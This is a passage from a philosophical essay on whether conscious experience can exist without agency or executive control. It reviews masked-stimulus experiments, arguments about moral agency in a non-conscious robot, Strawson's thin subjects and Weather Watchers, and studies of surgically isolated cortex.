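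Tal and Mudrik tested 269 people to get those 126. They excluded 74 for guessing the hidden stimuli better than chance, and most of the others for having too few usable trials. Excluding good guessers can produce a false effect, because some of the people who remain will have seen more than their scores suggest and were just unlucky on the test. But that would make unconscious addition easier to find, so it cannot explain why they didn't find it.

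Other results have also failed to replicate. A 2023 attempt to show that people can learn from rewards linked to hidden cues found evidence that they cannot, according to *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. Another team could not replicate a 2015 finding that hidden cues make people better at switching between tasks.

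*Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing* (Yaron, Faivre and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 26 null results from eight studies to check whether hidden stimuli had sped some people up and slowed others down, leaving no average effect. It used methods that can detect effects in opposite directions and found none. These results do not directly refute the experiments on task cues and stop signals, but they are a reason to be cautious about results from a dozen people.

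Pedale and colleagues looked for a limit to what people can do with something they do not see. Their 27 participants had to remember how high on the screen a target shape was. A visible cue indicated which shape to look for and its likely side, but the side was wrong on roughly a fifth of trials. To hide the target, the researchers showed it to one eye while flashing coloured squares at the other.

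When the cue was right, people who reported seeing nothing had a d′ of 0.15, slightly but significantly better than guessing. When it was wrong, they were at chance. With visible targets, d′ was 3.19 after a correct cue and 2.32 after a wrong one. So people could apparently retain a little information about an unseen target where they were already attending, but could not redirect their attention to find it elsewhere. Parts of the prefrontal cortex were more active than when there was no target, although Pedale and colleagues admit that this result would not survive correction for multiple comparisons.

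In *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?*, Remiszewski, Łacny and colleagues (2026) varied how much a task required people to do with a hidden word. The 40 participants gave advice on questions such as whether a friend should hire someone. The last word of the crucial sentence appeared for about 32 milliseconds between strings of random letters.

| Decision | What people knew beforehand | Hidden word | Correct answers |
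|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | They would learn whether Edward was clever or stupid | "clever" or "stupid" | 58% |
| With context | Mary wanted to hire a physicist | "physicist" or "accountant" | 54% |
| With inference | Mary wanted someone with a science degree | "physicist" or "accountant" | 52% |

The first two results were better than chance, but the third was not reliably so. When the last word was visible, people were right 94 per cent of the time. In a separate test, they could not tell hidden words from made-up ones, scoring 51 per cent.

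The difference between 54 and 52 per cent is too small to establish that reasoning requires consciousness while simpler decisions do not, and Remiszewski and colleagues do not claim such a boundary. Even the simplest decisions were far worse than they would have been if people had seen the word.

### Control in someone who is already conscious

The people in these experiments were awake, understood the instructions and knew what the shapes meant. *Momentary Conscious Pairing Eliminates Unconscious-Stimulus Influences on Task Selection* compares them to an athlete who decides in advance to run when the starting pistol sounds. The link between signal and response need not be an old habit. *The Flexible Nature of Unconscious Cognition* reports that hidden stop signals slowed people even when the signals' meaning changed from trial to trial, though people still had to keep track of what each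 signal meant.

An unseen stimulus can therefore trigger some executive control in a person who is otherwise conscious. This counts against the simple theory that people experience whatever affects their control systems. It may also be a problem for global workspace theory, which links experience to broadcasting across the brain. According to Tal and Mudrik, global workspace theory implies that unseen stimuli exert no top-down control over behaviour.

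A workspace theorist could answer that hidden signals reach some control areas without being broadcast widely. *Comparing the Neural Correlates of Conscious and Unconscious Conflict Control* offers some support for this. In that experiment, conflict that people could see activated a large network at the front and top of the brain, while conflict they could not see activated only part of it.

The limits on unconscious control don't show that experience makes the other kinds of control possible, either. Horga and Maia (2012), in *Conscious and unconscious processes in cognitive control*, propose that largely the same brain systems carry out conscious and unconscious processing, and that the two differ mainly in the quality of their representations. If so, masking a word may leave a representation too poor to be experienced or to reason with. As with blindsight, the experience and the ability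 would be missing together, and we could not tell whether the experience would have contributed anything.

### Could a moral agent have no experience?

No experiment on conscious people can show whether a whole agent could lack experience, but we can ask whether anything an agent has to do requires it. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines a team that wants to build a robot that is a moral agent but has no way to make it conscious. A moral agent, as Semler defines it, can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Semler argues that the robot could have all the main capacities this requires:

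- It could act intentionally, because it could have beliefs, desires and intentions. There need be nothing it is like to believe that Switzerland is a country, or to want a marker so that one can write on a whiteboard.
- It could have moral concepts. People can understand what sandpaper is without having touched any, and the robot could likewise know a great deal about pain without having felt it.
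- It could respond to moral reasons. It might notice that a shorter route home would injure a bystander, count this against taking that route, and choose differently if the facts changed.
- It could understand morality, in the sense that it could follow explanations of why something is wrong, put them in its own words and apply them to new cases.

The first of these arguments does not rule out the possibility that only something that has had experiences can have beliefs. A person may have a belief that feels like nothing, but that person also has many experiences. The masked-stimulus experiments have the same limitation. Semler can reply that the leading theories of belief define it by representation, behaviour or causal role, without reference to experience. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who accepts one of those theories.

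Most of Semler's opponents identify feeling as what the robot would lack. Carissa Véliz holds that a moral agent has to "feel the pull" of reasons. Semler agrees that feelings often guide people well, but points out that people can also make moral decisions from a more detached perspective, and that fear and self-interest often mislead them. Semler thinks that if we learned that no feelings had influenced someone's careful and adaptable moral decisions, we would not conclude that the person was unresponsive to reasons.

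Elisa Aaltola argues that psychopaths are good at working out what other people feel but do not share those feelings, whereas autistic people share them but find them harder to work out. Since it is psychopaths who seem to be impaired as moral agents, she concludes that sharing feelings is what matters for moral agency. Semler replies that something else might explain how psychopaths behave. This is a fair objection, because psychopaths differ from other people in several ways and the comparison does not establish which difference is responsible.

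Rodogno makes a related claim about the concept of wrongness, comparing someone without moral emotions to a blind person who uses a device to identify colours. The blind person could draw most of the conclusions that sighted people draw about colour, but would not grasp why some colours seem calming. Semler thinks this sets the standard for having a concept too high, since the blind person could still learn that blue calms people and even find out how it affects the brain.

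Semler is convincing about obligations. A robot that knew what causes pain, knew that people want to avoid it and treated this as a reason would know what it ought to do. It is less clear that the robot would understand why. If pain is bad because of how it feels, the robot would be much like Mary in her black-and-white room. It could explain that hurting people is wrong because pain feels bad, without knowing what pain feels like. People who have never had gout can see why it would be wrong to give it to someone, but unlike the robot, they have felt other pains.

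Even if Semler is right about all four capacities, it does not follow that the team could build the robot. The argument shows at most that we can describe these capacities without mentioning experience. A functionalist could accept that and still think anything with all four would be conscious. Semler also appeals to a philosophical zombie, which would use moral concepts just as we do because it is our functional duplicate. This will not persuade anyone who thinks such a duplicate would have experiences.

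### Cohen and Dennett's perfect experiment

Some neuroscientists think that experience can also occur without being available to any of the systems that reason, decide and report. Victor Lamme, for example, holds that people have a visual experience when signals pass back and forth between visual areas, whether or not the rest of the brain can use the result. Cohen and Dennett, in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function*, argue that no experiment could ever support such a theory. They imagine the best one possible:

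1. Surgeons cut the connections from a patient's colour areas to higher brain areas, but leave the activity within the colour areas exactly as it was.
2. The patient looks at a red apple and recognises it by its shape.
3. The patient says that the apple has no colour.
4. If red used to make the patient tense or excited, it no longer does, because those reactions also depend on the missing connections.
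5. A theory like Lamme's implies that the patient is still experiencing red.

Cohen and Dennett ask what could count against the theory if the patient's own denial does not. They conclude that any theory of this kind is outside science. Attaching a loudspeaker to the colour areas would not help, since a loudspeaker cannot choose what to say. A device that could choose might report seeing red, but they think this would be because the colour information had now reached the functions that consciousness requires.

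They use "function" to mean mental abilities rather than outward behaviour. They accept that a completely paralysed person can be conscious, because that person can still pay attention, remember things and decide what they would do if they could move.

They also dispute one of the main pieces of evidence for experience without access, Sperling's experiment with grids of letters. When later researchers replaced some of the letters with letter-like shapes, people still claimed to have seen only letters. This is good evidence that people overestimate how much detail they experience, but it does not show that they never experience more than they can use.

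In the perfect experiment, the patient would deny seeing red whether or not the isolated colour areas had an experience of it, because the surgery prevents those areas from influencing what the patient says. Asking the patient therefore could not confirm or rule out an isolated experience of red. If this makes Lamme's claim untestable, then the claim that the isolated areas experience nothing is untestable too.

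Something can exist even if nobody can detect it. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains what they can observe, and then rely on what it implies about things they cannot. They could do this here if signals passing between visual areas explained people's reported experiences better than anything else did. But whenever people report an experience, they also have access to it, so these cases cannot easily show whether the local signals are enough by themselves or produce experience only together with access. Cohen and Dennett have therefore found a serious obstacle to establishing theories like Lamme's, but not a reason to think that experience isolated from access is impossible.

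Even if the isolated colour areas experienced red, the patient would be a counterexample only to theories that require executive control or access. A functionalist could still say that the experience consisted in what the neurons in those areas were doing, which the surgery left unchanged.

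## Experience without an agent

Block imagines an animal that is in pain but too brain-damaged to do anything organised about it. Such an animal would have experience without being an agent. This is different from an experience that nobody has, and from one in which a person loses all sense of self. A reader absorbed in a novel, for example, may not think about themselves for an hour, but they are still picturing the scenes and turning the pages.

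### Does every experience belong to someone?

In *What is the relation between an experience, the subject of the experience*, Strawson argues that the claim that an experience could occur without a subject is crazy on its most natural reading. If there is something it is like to have a toothache, it must be like that for someone or something. He adds that if intense pain could occur with nobody in pain, which he thinks is impossible, there would be no point in stopping it, because nobody would be suffering.

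The subject does not have to be a soul, or anything that lasts. Strawson distinguishes three uses of the term:

- In the "thick" use, the subject is the whole human being or animal.
- In the "traditional" use, it is an inner self that continues to exist during dreamless sleep.
- In the "thin" use, it exists only while an experience is going on.

Strawson uses "thin subject" to mean whatever has an experience, for only as long as the experience lasts, so he thinks anyone who believes in experiences should accept thin subjects. He bets that human ones last about three seconds at most. If experience filled a sixteen-hour day, there would be more than 19,000 of them, each made of brain activity that forms and then gives way to the next.

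Many Buddhist philosophers hold that a person is a series of brief physical and mental events with no owner. An early text compares a person to a chariot, which is nothing more than its wheels, axle and other parts. The fifth-century commentator Buddhaghosa wrote that there is suffering but no one who suffers. Strawson thinks nothing in Buddhism challenges his claim. He quotes an account of meditation in which the perceiver turns out to be "only the subject side of a momentary experience", which is close to a thin subject.

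Śāntideva, an eighth-century Buddhist, argued that since no suffering has an owner, we have as much reason to prevent other people's as our own. Strawson can agree if this means only that no lasting self owns the pain. But if it means that the pain hurts nobody even while it lasts, Strawson's objection seems right, because it is hard to see what would then be bad about it. In either case, a thin subject only has to have the experience, not choose or control anything.

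### Losing the sense of self

Some philosophers and neuroscientists claim that every conscious state includes an awareness of oneself. Millière (2020), in *The varieties of selflessness*, suspects that they often disagree because they mean different things, and lists six:

- thinking about oneself
- being aware of one's location as one's own
- being aware of one's body as one's own
- being aware of one's bodily actions as one's own
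- being aware of one's mental states as one's own
- being aware of one's mental actions, such as working out a sum, as one's own

Millière calls a state "partially selfless" if it lacks some of these six forms of self-awareness and "totally selfless" if it lacks every form. Partially selfless states seem fairly common. Someone solving an equation need not be thinking about themselves, some people report dreams in which they had no body, and some people with schizophrenia say that thoughts in their heads are not theirs. Millière argues that each of the six is plausibly missing from some conscious state, so none is necessary for consciousness.

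The evidence for totally selfless states is weaker, and Millière calls it preliminary. Much of it comes from people who have taken psychedelic drugs and say their self disappeared while experience continued. The philosopher Chris Letheby has argued that some of these states lack even the faint sense that the experience is one's own. Thomas Metzinger, another philosopher, collected more than 500 reports from meditators for a 2024 book on what he calls pure awareness. Some reports describe being awake and aware with no thoughts and no sense of being anyone.

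Critics can object that nobody could remember such a state:

1. People report these states afterwards, from memory.
2. To remember an experience from the inside is to remember it as one's own.
3. So the experience must have included a sense that it was one's own.

The third step does not follow, because a person may add the sense of ownership when they recall the experience. Similarly, someone who remembers a mountain view can work out that they were standing on a balcony, even if they weren't thinking about it at the time.

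It is harder to rule out that the person experienced nothing, or something quite ordinary, and put the story together later. Drugs can disrupt memory, and many meditators have learned from their teachers to expect the self to disappear. A report during the state would be better evidence, but anyone who could think "I have no sense of self now" would be thinking about themselves. The reports are therefore good evidence that people can lose much of their sense of self, but much weaker evidence that they can lose all of it.

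A person who has lost the sense of self may still be an agent. Some neurological patients have a hand that skilfully reaches for and grasps objects, although they insist that they are not moving it. A meditator who feels that nobody is meditating may have decided to sit for an hour, and would presumably get up in an emergency.

### The Weather Watchers

In a 1994 passage quoted in Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), Strawson tried to describe conscious beings that do not act at all. His "Weather Watchers" are intelligent creatures who spend their lives fixed to one spot and are "profoundly interested in the local weather". They feel, think, and have beliefs and desires, but they cannot move or signal to one another and are not even disposed to.

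Strawson's immediate target was the idea that to want something is to be disposed to get it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the most widely held theory of desire. The theory appeals to dispositions rather than actions because someone may crave a mango without being willing to go to the shop. A Weather Watcher who longs for sunshine seems to have the desire without the disposition.

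A defender of the theory could say that the Weather Watcher would bring about sunshine if it were able to. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, thinks this reply makes the theory trivial. If "able to" covers any change to the creature and its surroundings, then everyone who wants something has the disposition automatically, and the theory no longer explains what wanting is.

Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees that the story refutes the theory, but finds little argument for Strawson's further claim that desire is essentially tied to pleasant and unpleasant experience. Their disagreement does not affect whether experience can be separated from agency, because even if desire did require a disposition to act, a creature that felt the sun's warmth and saw the clouds but wanted nothing would still have experiences.

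#### What makes a state the state it is?

Functionalists can object that if a Weather Watcher's states never lead to behaviour, nothing makes one state a hope and another a fear. This would be a serious problem for a behaviourist, but Block describes functionalism as the view that mental states are dispositions to act *and to have other mental states*, and the Weather Watchers lack only the dispositions to act. A dark cloud can still make a Weather Watcher expect rain, and the expectation can still lead to disappointment.

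The loss of behaviour may nevertheless leave too little to tell some states apart. Suppose that a theory of the Weather Watchers contained only these rules:

- Hoping for rain and then seeing rain causes pleasure.
- Hoping for rain and then seeing a dry sky causes dismay.
- Dreading rain and then seeing rain causes dismay.
- Dreading rain and then seeing a dry sky causes pleasure.

If we swap "hoping" with "dreading" and "pleasure" with "dismay", we get the same four rules in a different order. So any state that fits the role of hope fits the role of dread equally well. In humans, behaviour would distinguish the two, because people pursue what they hope for and avoid what they dread. In Weather Watchers, the difference would have to be internal. Perhaps dismay narrows their attention and pleasure lets it wander. A functionalist can add such details, but there may not always be enough of them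 to tell hope from dread.

Strawson would say that pleasure and dismay differ in how they feel, whatever they cause. In *Mental Reality*, he explores the view that only experience has mental content in its own right. On this view, Louis, a man in dreamless sleep, likes black olives in roughly the way that a disc on a shelf is a recording of a Beethoven quartet. Nothing mental is going on in him, just as no music is playing in the room. If someone wired his sleeping brain to a machine that turned neural patterns into coloured lights, the brain would be no more about olives than about the lights. A Weather Watcher's experiences would already have content without needing dispositions to provide it.

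Strawson calls this an intuition, not an argument. A functionalist could draw the opposite lesson from the light show, that the content of a brain state depends on what the brain is connected to.

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff extends this idea to experience in *Thoughts About a Solution to the Mind-Body Problem*. His example is the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. He thinks that how the cube looks is determined by how the person is ready to behave, speak and think in response, and not by activity in the visual cortex by itself. But a Weather Watcher could be ready to think that a cloud was low and heavy, even if it could never act on that thought or express it. Zuboff's view therefore rules out the Weather Watchers only if a readiness to think is not enough for experience.

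Owens (2014) defends a theory on which beliefs and desires are dispositions to act, think and feel. The Weather Watchers might have beliefs and desires on this theory, since they can think and feel. But the theory presupposes feeling, so it cannot be used to derive experience from function.

Lewis's version of functionalism has more trouble here. He could say that a paralysed person is in pain because they are in the state that typically makes human beings wince. But no Weather Watcher has ever winced, so he can't identify a Weather Watcher's pain by how its species typically behaves. He would have to define its pain by internal causes and effects alone, or deny that it feels pain.

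The story seems coherent, but it separates experience from overt behaviour more clearly than from agency. A Weather Watcher that decides to work out whether tomorrow will be dry, and keeps its mind on the problem, is pursuing a goal by controlling its thoughts. To remove agency altogether, we would have to suppose that its thoughts just occur to it. Strawson says that even when he writes, he waits for the right words to come to mind through a process he knows nothing about. It is fairly easy to imagine a creature whose whole mental life is like that.

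#### Can a creature that never moves see?

Enactive theorists such as Noë object that perceiving consists partly of knowing how our own movements would change what we see. A creature that had always been rooted to the ground would lack this knowledge, so it might have light-sensitive organs but never see a cloud.

In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark except for sessions in a striped drum. One kitten in each pair walked around, and its movements pulled the other along in a small gondola. Both saw much the same things. The walking kitten later behaved normally, but the passive one did not blink when an object approached, or put out its paws when the experimenters lowered it towards a surface.

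Held and Hein's experiment is good evidence that kittens need to move to learn to use their eyes. But it measured the kittens' behavior, not their experience. The passive kittens may have seen the surface without knowing how to reach for it. Even if they saw abnormally, this might only mean that moving helps a visual system develop, not that knowing how to move is part of seeing.

Weather Watchers could also learn how appearances change without moving themselves, since clouds drift past them and show different sides. An enactive theorist may reply that this is only knowledge of how clouds move, and that seeing a cloud as a solid thing in space requires knowing what one's own movements would reveal. This reply might well limit how closely their vision could resemble ours. It is less convincing about feeling warm or having a headache, since neither seems to have hidden sides that movement could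 reveal. A being that had only such sensations would be enough to show that experience is possible without action.

### Paralysed but still an agent

Damage to the brainstem can cause locked-in syndrome, in which a person is awake and thinks clearly but can move only their eyes. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor with the syndrome, was clearly an agent, because he composed a memoir in his head and dictated it by blinking to choose each letter.

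Some people with motor neurone disease lose even their eye movements. In 2022, researchers reported that one such man had learned to spell out sentences by controlling the activity of neurons near electrodes in his brain. He asked for particular foods and for music. Before he had the electrodes, he could presumably want these things and plan how to ask for them, but nobody else could have known.

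Cases like this show that people can be conscious without any ability to behave. But they are poor examples of experience without an agent, because these patients still make decisions and direct their thoughts. The patients also once moved normally, so an enactive theorist can say they still know what moving would be like.

### Cortex cut off from the world

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy with a hemispherotomy, which disconnects the damaged half of the cortex from the other hemisphere, the thalamus and the brainstem. They leave the disconnected tissue in the skull with its blood supply, and in some patients it still receives signals about smell. The patient wakes up and talks to the doctors, but only the connected hemisphere controls the patient's speech.

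The isolated half of the brain may also have experiences, perhaps something like dreams. Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini would call it an "island of awareness" if it did. Such experiences could not influence anything the patient did.

In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of experience in surgically isolated cortex, using electrical recordings from the scalps of 10 children. Surgeons isolated a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large region at the back and side of the brain in the other three. The researchers recorded from the children while they were awake, before the operation and again between about seven months and three years after it.

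After surgery, large slow waves, with fewer than two cycles per second, appeared over the isolated cortex. To compare these recordings with sleep, Colombo and colleagues measured how steeply the signal's power falls as frequency rises. They fitted a curve of roughly this form:

power = c × frequencyᵇ

Here c is a constant, and b, the spectral exponent, is negative. If b is −2, doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter, and if b is −3, to an eighth. A more negative exponent means slow activity dominates. The exponent typically becomes more negative in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. Researchers have also tested it as a marker of consciousness in locked-in patients and people dreaming under ketamine, who have experiences but cannot respond normally.

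In recordings from 44 other children, the exponent fell as sleep got deeper. The surgical patients' connected hemispheres had values close to those of waking children, but their isolated cortex had values typical of deep sleep. The connected hemispheres had also lost their links to the other side, but their activity didn't slow significantly, so the slow waves in the isolated cortex probably came from losing signals from the thalamus and brainstem.

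Colombo and colleagues take this as provisional evidence that awareness in the isolated cortex was absent or reduced. Slow waves reflect brief periods when neurons fall silent together, and many scientists think these silences interrupt the complex exchanges that consciousness requires. In one large survey, people in the deepest stage of sleep had no experience to report about 70 per cent of the time.

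But in a substantial minority of cases, sleepers did report something. Children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, have strong slow waves while they are awake and plainly conscious. Scalp electrodes can also miss small regions where activity is more like that of waking. The isolated cortex also differed from a cortex in normal deep sleep, as its waves were smaller and slower and it lacked sleep spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus helps to produce.

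#### A network that survived

Brain scans seem to suggest the opposite. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) reported in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* that networks of coordinated activity had survived in isolated hemispheres. Colombo and colleagues describe this as a study of two children in which a computer classifier rated the isolated hemisphere as similar to the brains of minimally conscious patients.

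Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned a larger group with functional MRI to study the default-mode network, a set of areas that become more active when people remember, daydream or think about the future. They analysed 26 patients and 24 healthy volunteers, but only eight of the isolated hemispheres were intact enough in the relevant areas to include.

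In those eight, activity at the back of the network still rose and fell with activity at the front. In healthy brains, other areas tend to become less active when the network becomes more active, but this pattern was significantly weaker in the isolated hemispheres. Two patients also had scans from before surgery, when each had one network that spanned both hemispheres. After surgery, each had a separate network on each side.

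Bauer and colleagues conclude that the isolated hemisphere meets a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. The evidence that the condition is necessary is mixed. They cite studies in which the network broke down in unconscious patients and under anaesthesia. Colombo and colleagues point out that it can also break down during vivid psychedelic experiences, and can persist in deep sleep, coma and anaesthesia. If so, finding the network in an isolated hemisphere does little to show that the hemisphere is aware. Also, with only eight hemispheres, finding no difference in the positive links doesn't show that they were normal.

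The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Bauer and colleagues measured changes in blood oxygen that take between about 12 seconds and two minutes to complete a cycle, and asked which areas changed together. Colombo and colleagues measured electrical activity, which changes many times faster, and asked how much of it consisted of slow waves. Two areas could both produce sleep-like waves while their overall activity still rose and fell together, as happens in ordinary sleep. The patients also differed, since Colombo's were young children studied before surgery and most of Bauer's were adults when scanned.

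Neither study settles whether there is any experience in the isolated cortex. Researchers learned what slow waves and network activity normally indicate by comparing them with what people said or did. An isolated hemisphere cannot say or do anything, and unlike the brains in those comparisons, it works without a thalamus. Cohen and Dennett raised the same problem about isolated colour areas. Colombo and colleagues suggest stimulating the isolated cortex with magnetic pulses and, where the smell pathway is intact, testing whether it distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar smells. The results could make awareness seem more or less likely, but interpreting them would still depend on what we know about connected brains.

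### What this would mean for functionalism

If an isolated hemisphere did dream, that would refute the view that experience requires control over behaviour. But it might not show that experience can occur without executive control, because an isolated hemisphere has its own prefrontal cortex, which might still hold information or select between thoughts. Experience in the isolated part of the brain in one of the three children whose frontal lobes remained connected would be better evidence, because that part lacked prefrontal cortex.

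It would not refute functionalism in general. A functionalist could say, as with the isolated colour areas, that the dream consisted in what the isolated neurons were doing, and could say the same about a Weather Watcher's experiences. To show that experience does not require a functional role, one would have to remove the role inside the brain as well.

Bartlett, in *Against the necessity of functional roles for conscious experience*, discusses an attempt to do this by the philosopher Michael Antony:

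1. A region of Sam's brain becomes active, and he feels pain.
2. A signal sets off from there to the region he would use to plan how to get relief, perhaps by finding some aspirin.
3. Before it arrives, a device disables the planning region.
4. The pain region is as active as before, but it can no longer cause a plan, so it has lost part of the role that defines pain.
5. If that role is necessary for pain, Sam's pain stops.

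Antony finds this hard to believe, because the planning region had not yet done anything. If functionalists say pain can survive the loss of one effect, the device can disable as many regions as their definition requires. They cannot reply that the pain region *would* cause a plan if the rest of the brain were working. By that standard, the temperature of a cup of coffee could be a pain, since it too would cause a plan if someone connected it to the right machinery.

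Functionalists can reply that Sam's pain never consisted only of activity in the pain region, which they call its core realiser. The total realiser also includes the other regions that this activity is ready to affect. Disabling one of them would then remove part of the pain, even if it was idle at the time. Bartlett accepts that this answers Antony's intuition, and offers a different argument. Suppose that Sam is grimacing and attending to his pain:

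1. The planning region does not cause the grimace, so disabling it cannot immediately stop the grimace.
2. If Sam's pain stopped, he would very likely stop grimacing at once.
3. So disabling the planning region does not stop his pain.

Bartlett compares the planning region to a car's wheels. Pressing the brake pedal slows the wheels and turns on the tail-lights, but the lights would come on even without the wheels. This supports the first premise, but it also suggests a problem with the second, because the tail-lights come on even though a car without wheels is not braking. A functionalist could likewise say that Sam's grimace continues after the pain has gone, because the same activity in the pain region still causes it.

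Bartlett thinks this would be a bold prediction. It implies that surgeons could end the pain of hundreds of people in this way without making any of them look or sound different. The prediction is implausible, and it is awkward for role functionalists, who already struggle to explain how pain causes anything that the underlying neural activity does not. Lewis can avoid it because he identifies human pain with whatever state typically fills the role in human beings. If that state is activity in the pain region, Sam is still in pain.

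A role functionalist could also define pain more narrowly, by how neurons within the pain region affect one another. Disabling the planning region would then make no difference. But this definition would leave out avoiding damage and seeking relief, which made a functional account of pain plausible.

Even if Bartlett's argument shows that experience can occur without its usual role, it does not show that the role can occur without experience. Sam could still be in pain after losing the role, and every system that had the whole role could be in pain too.
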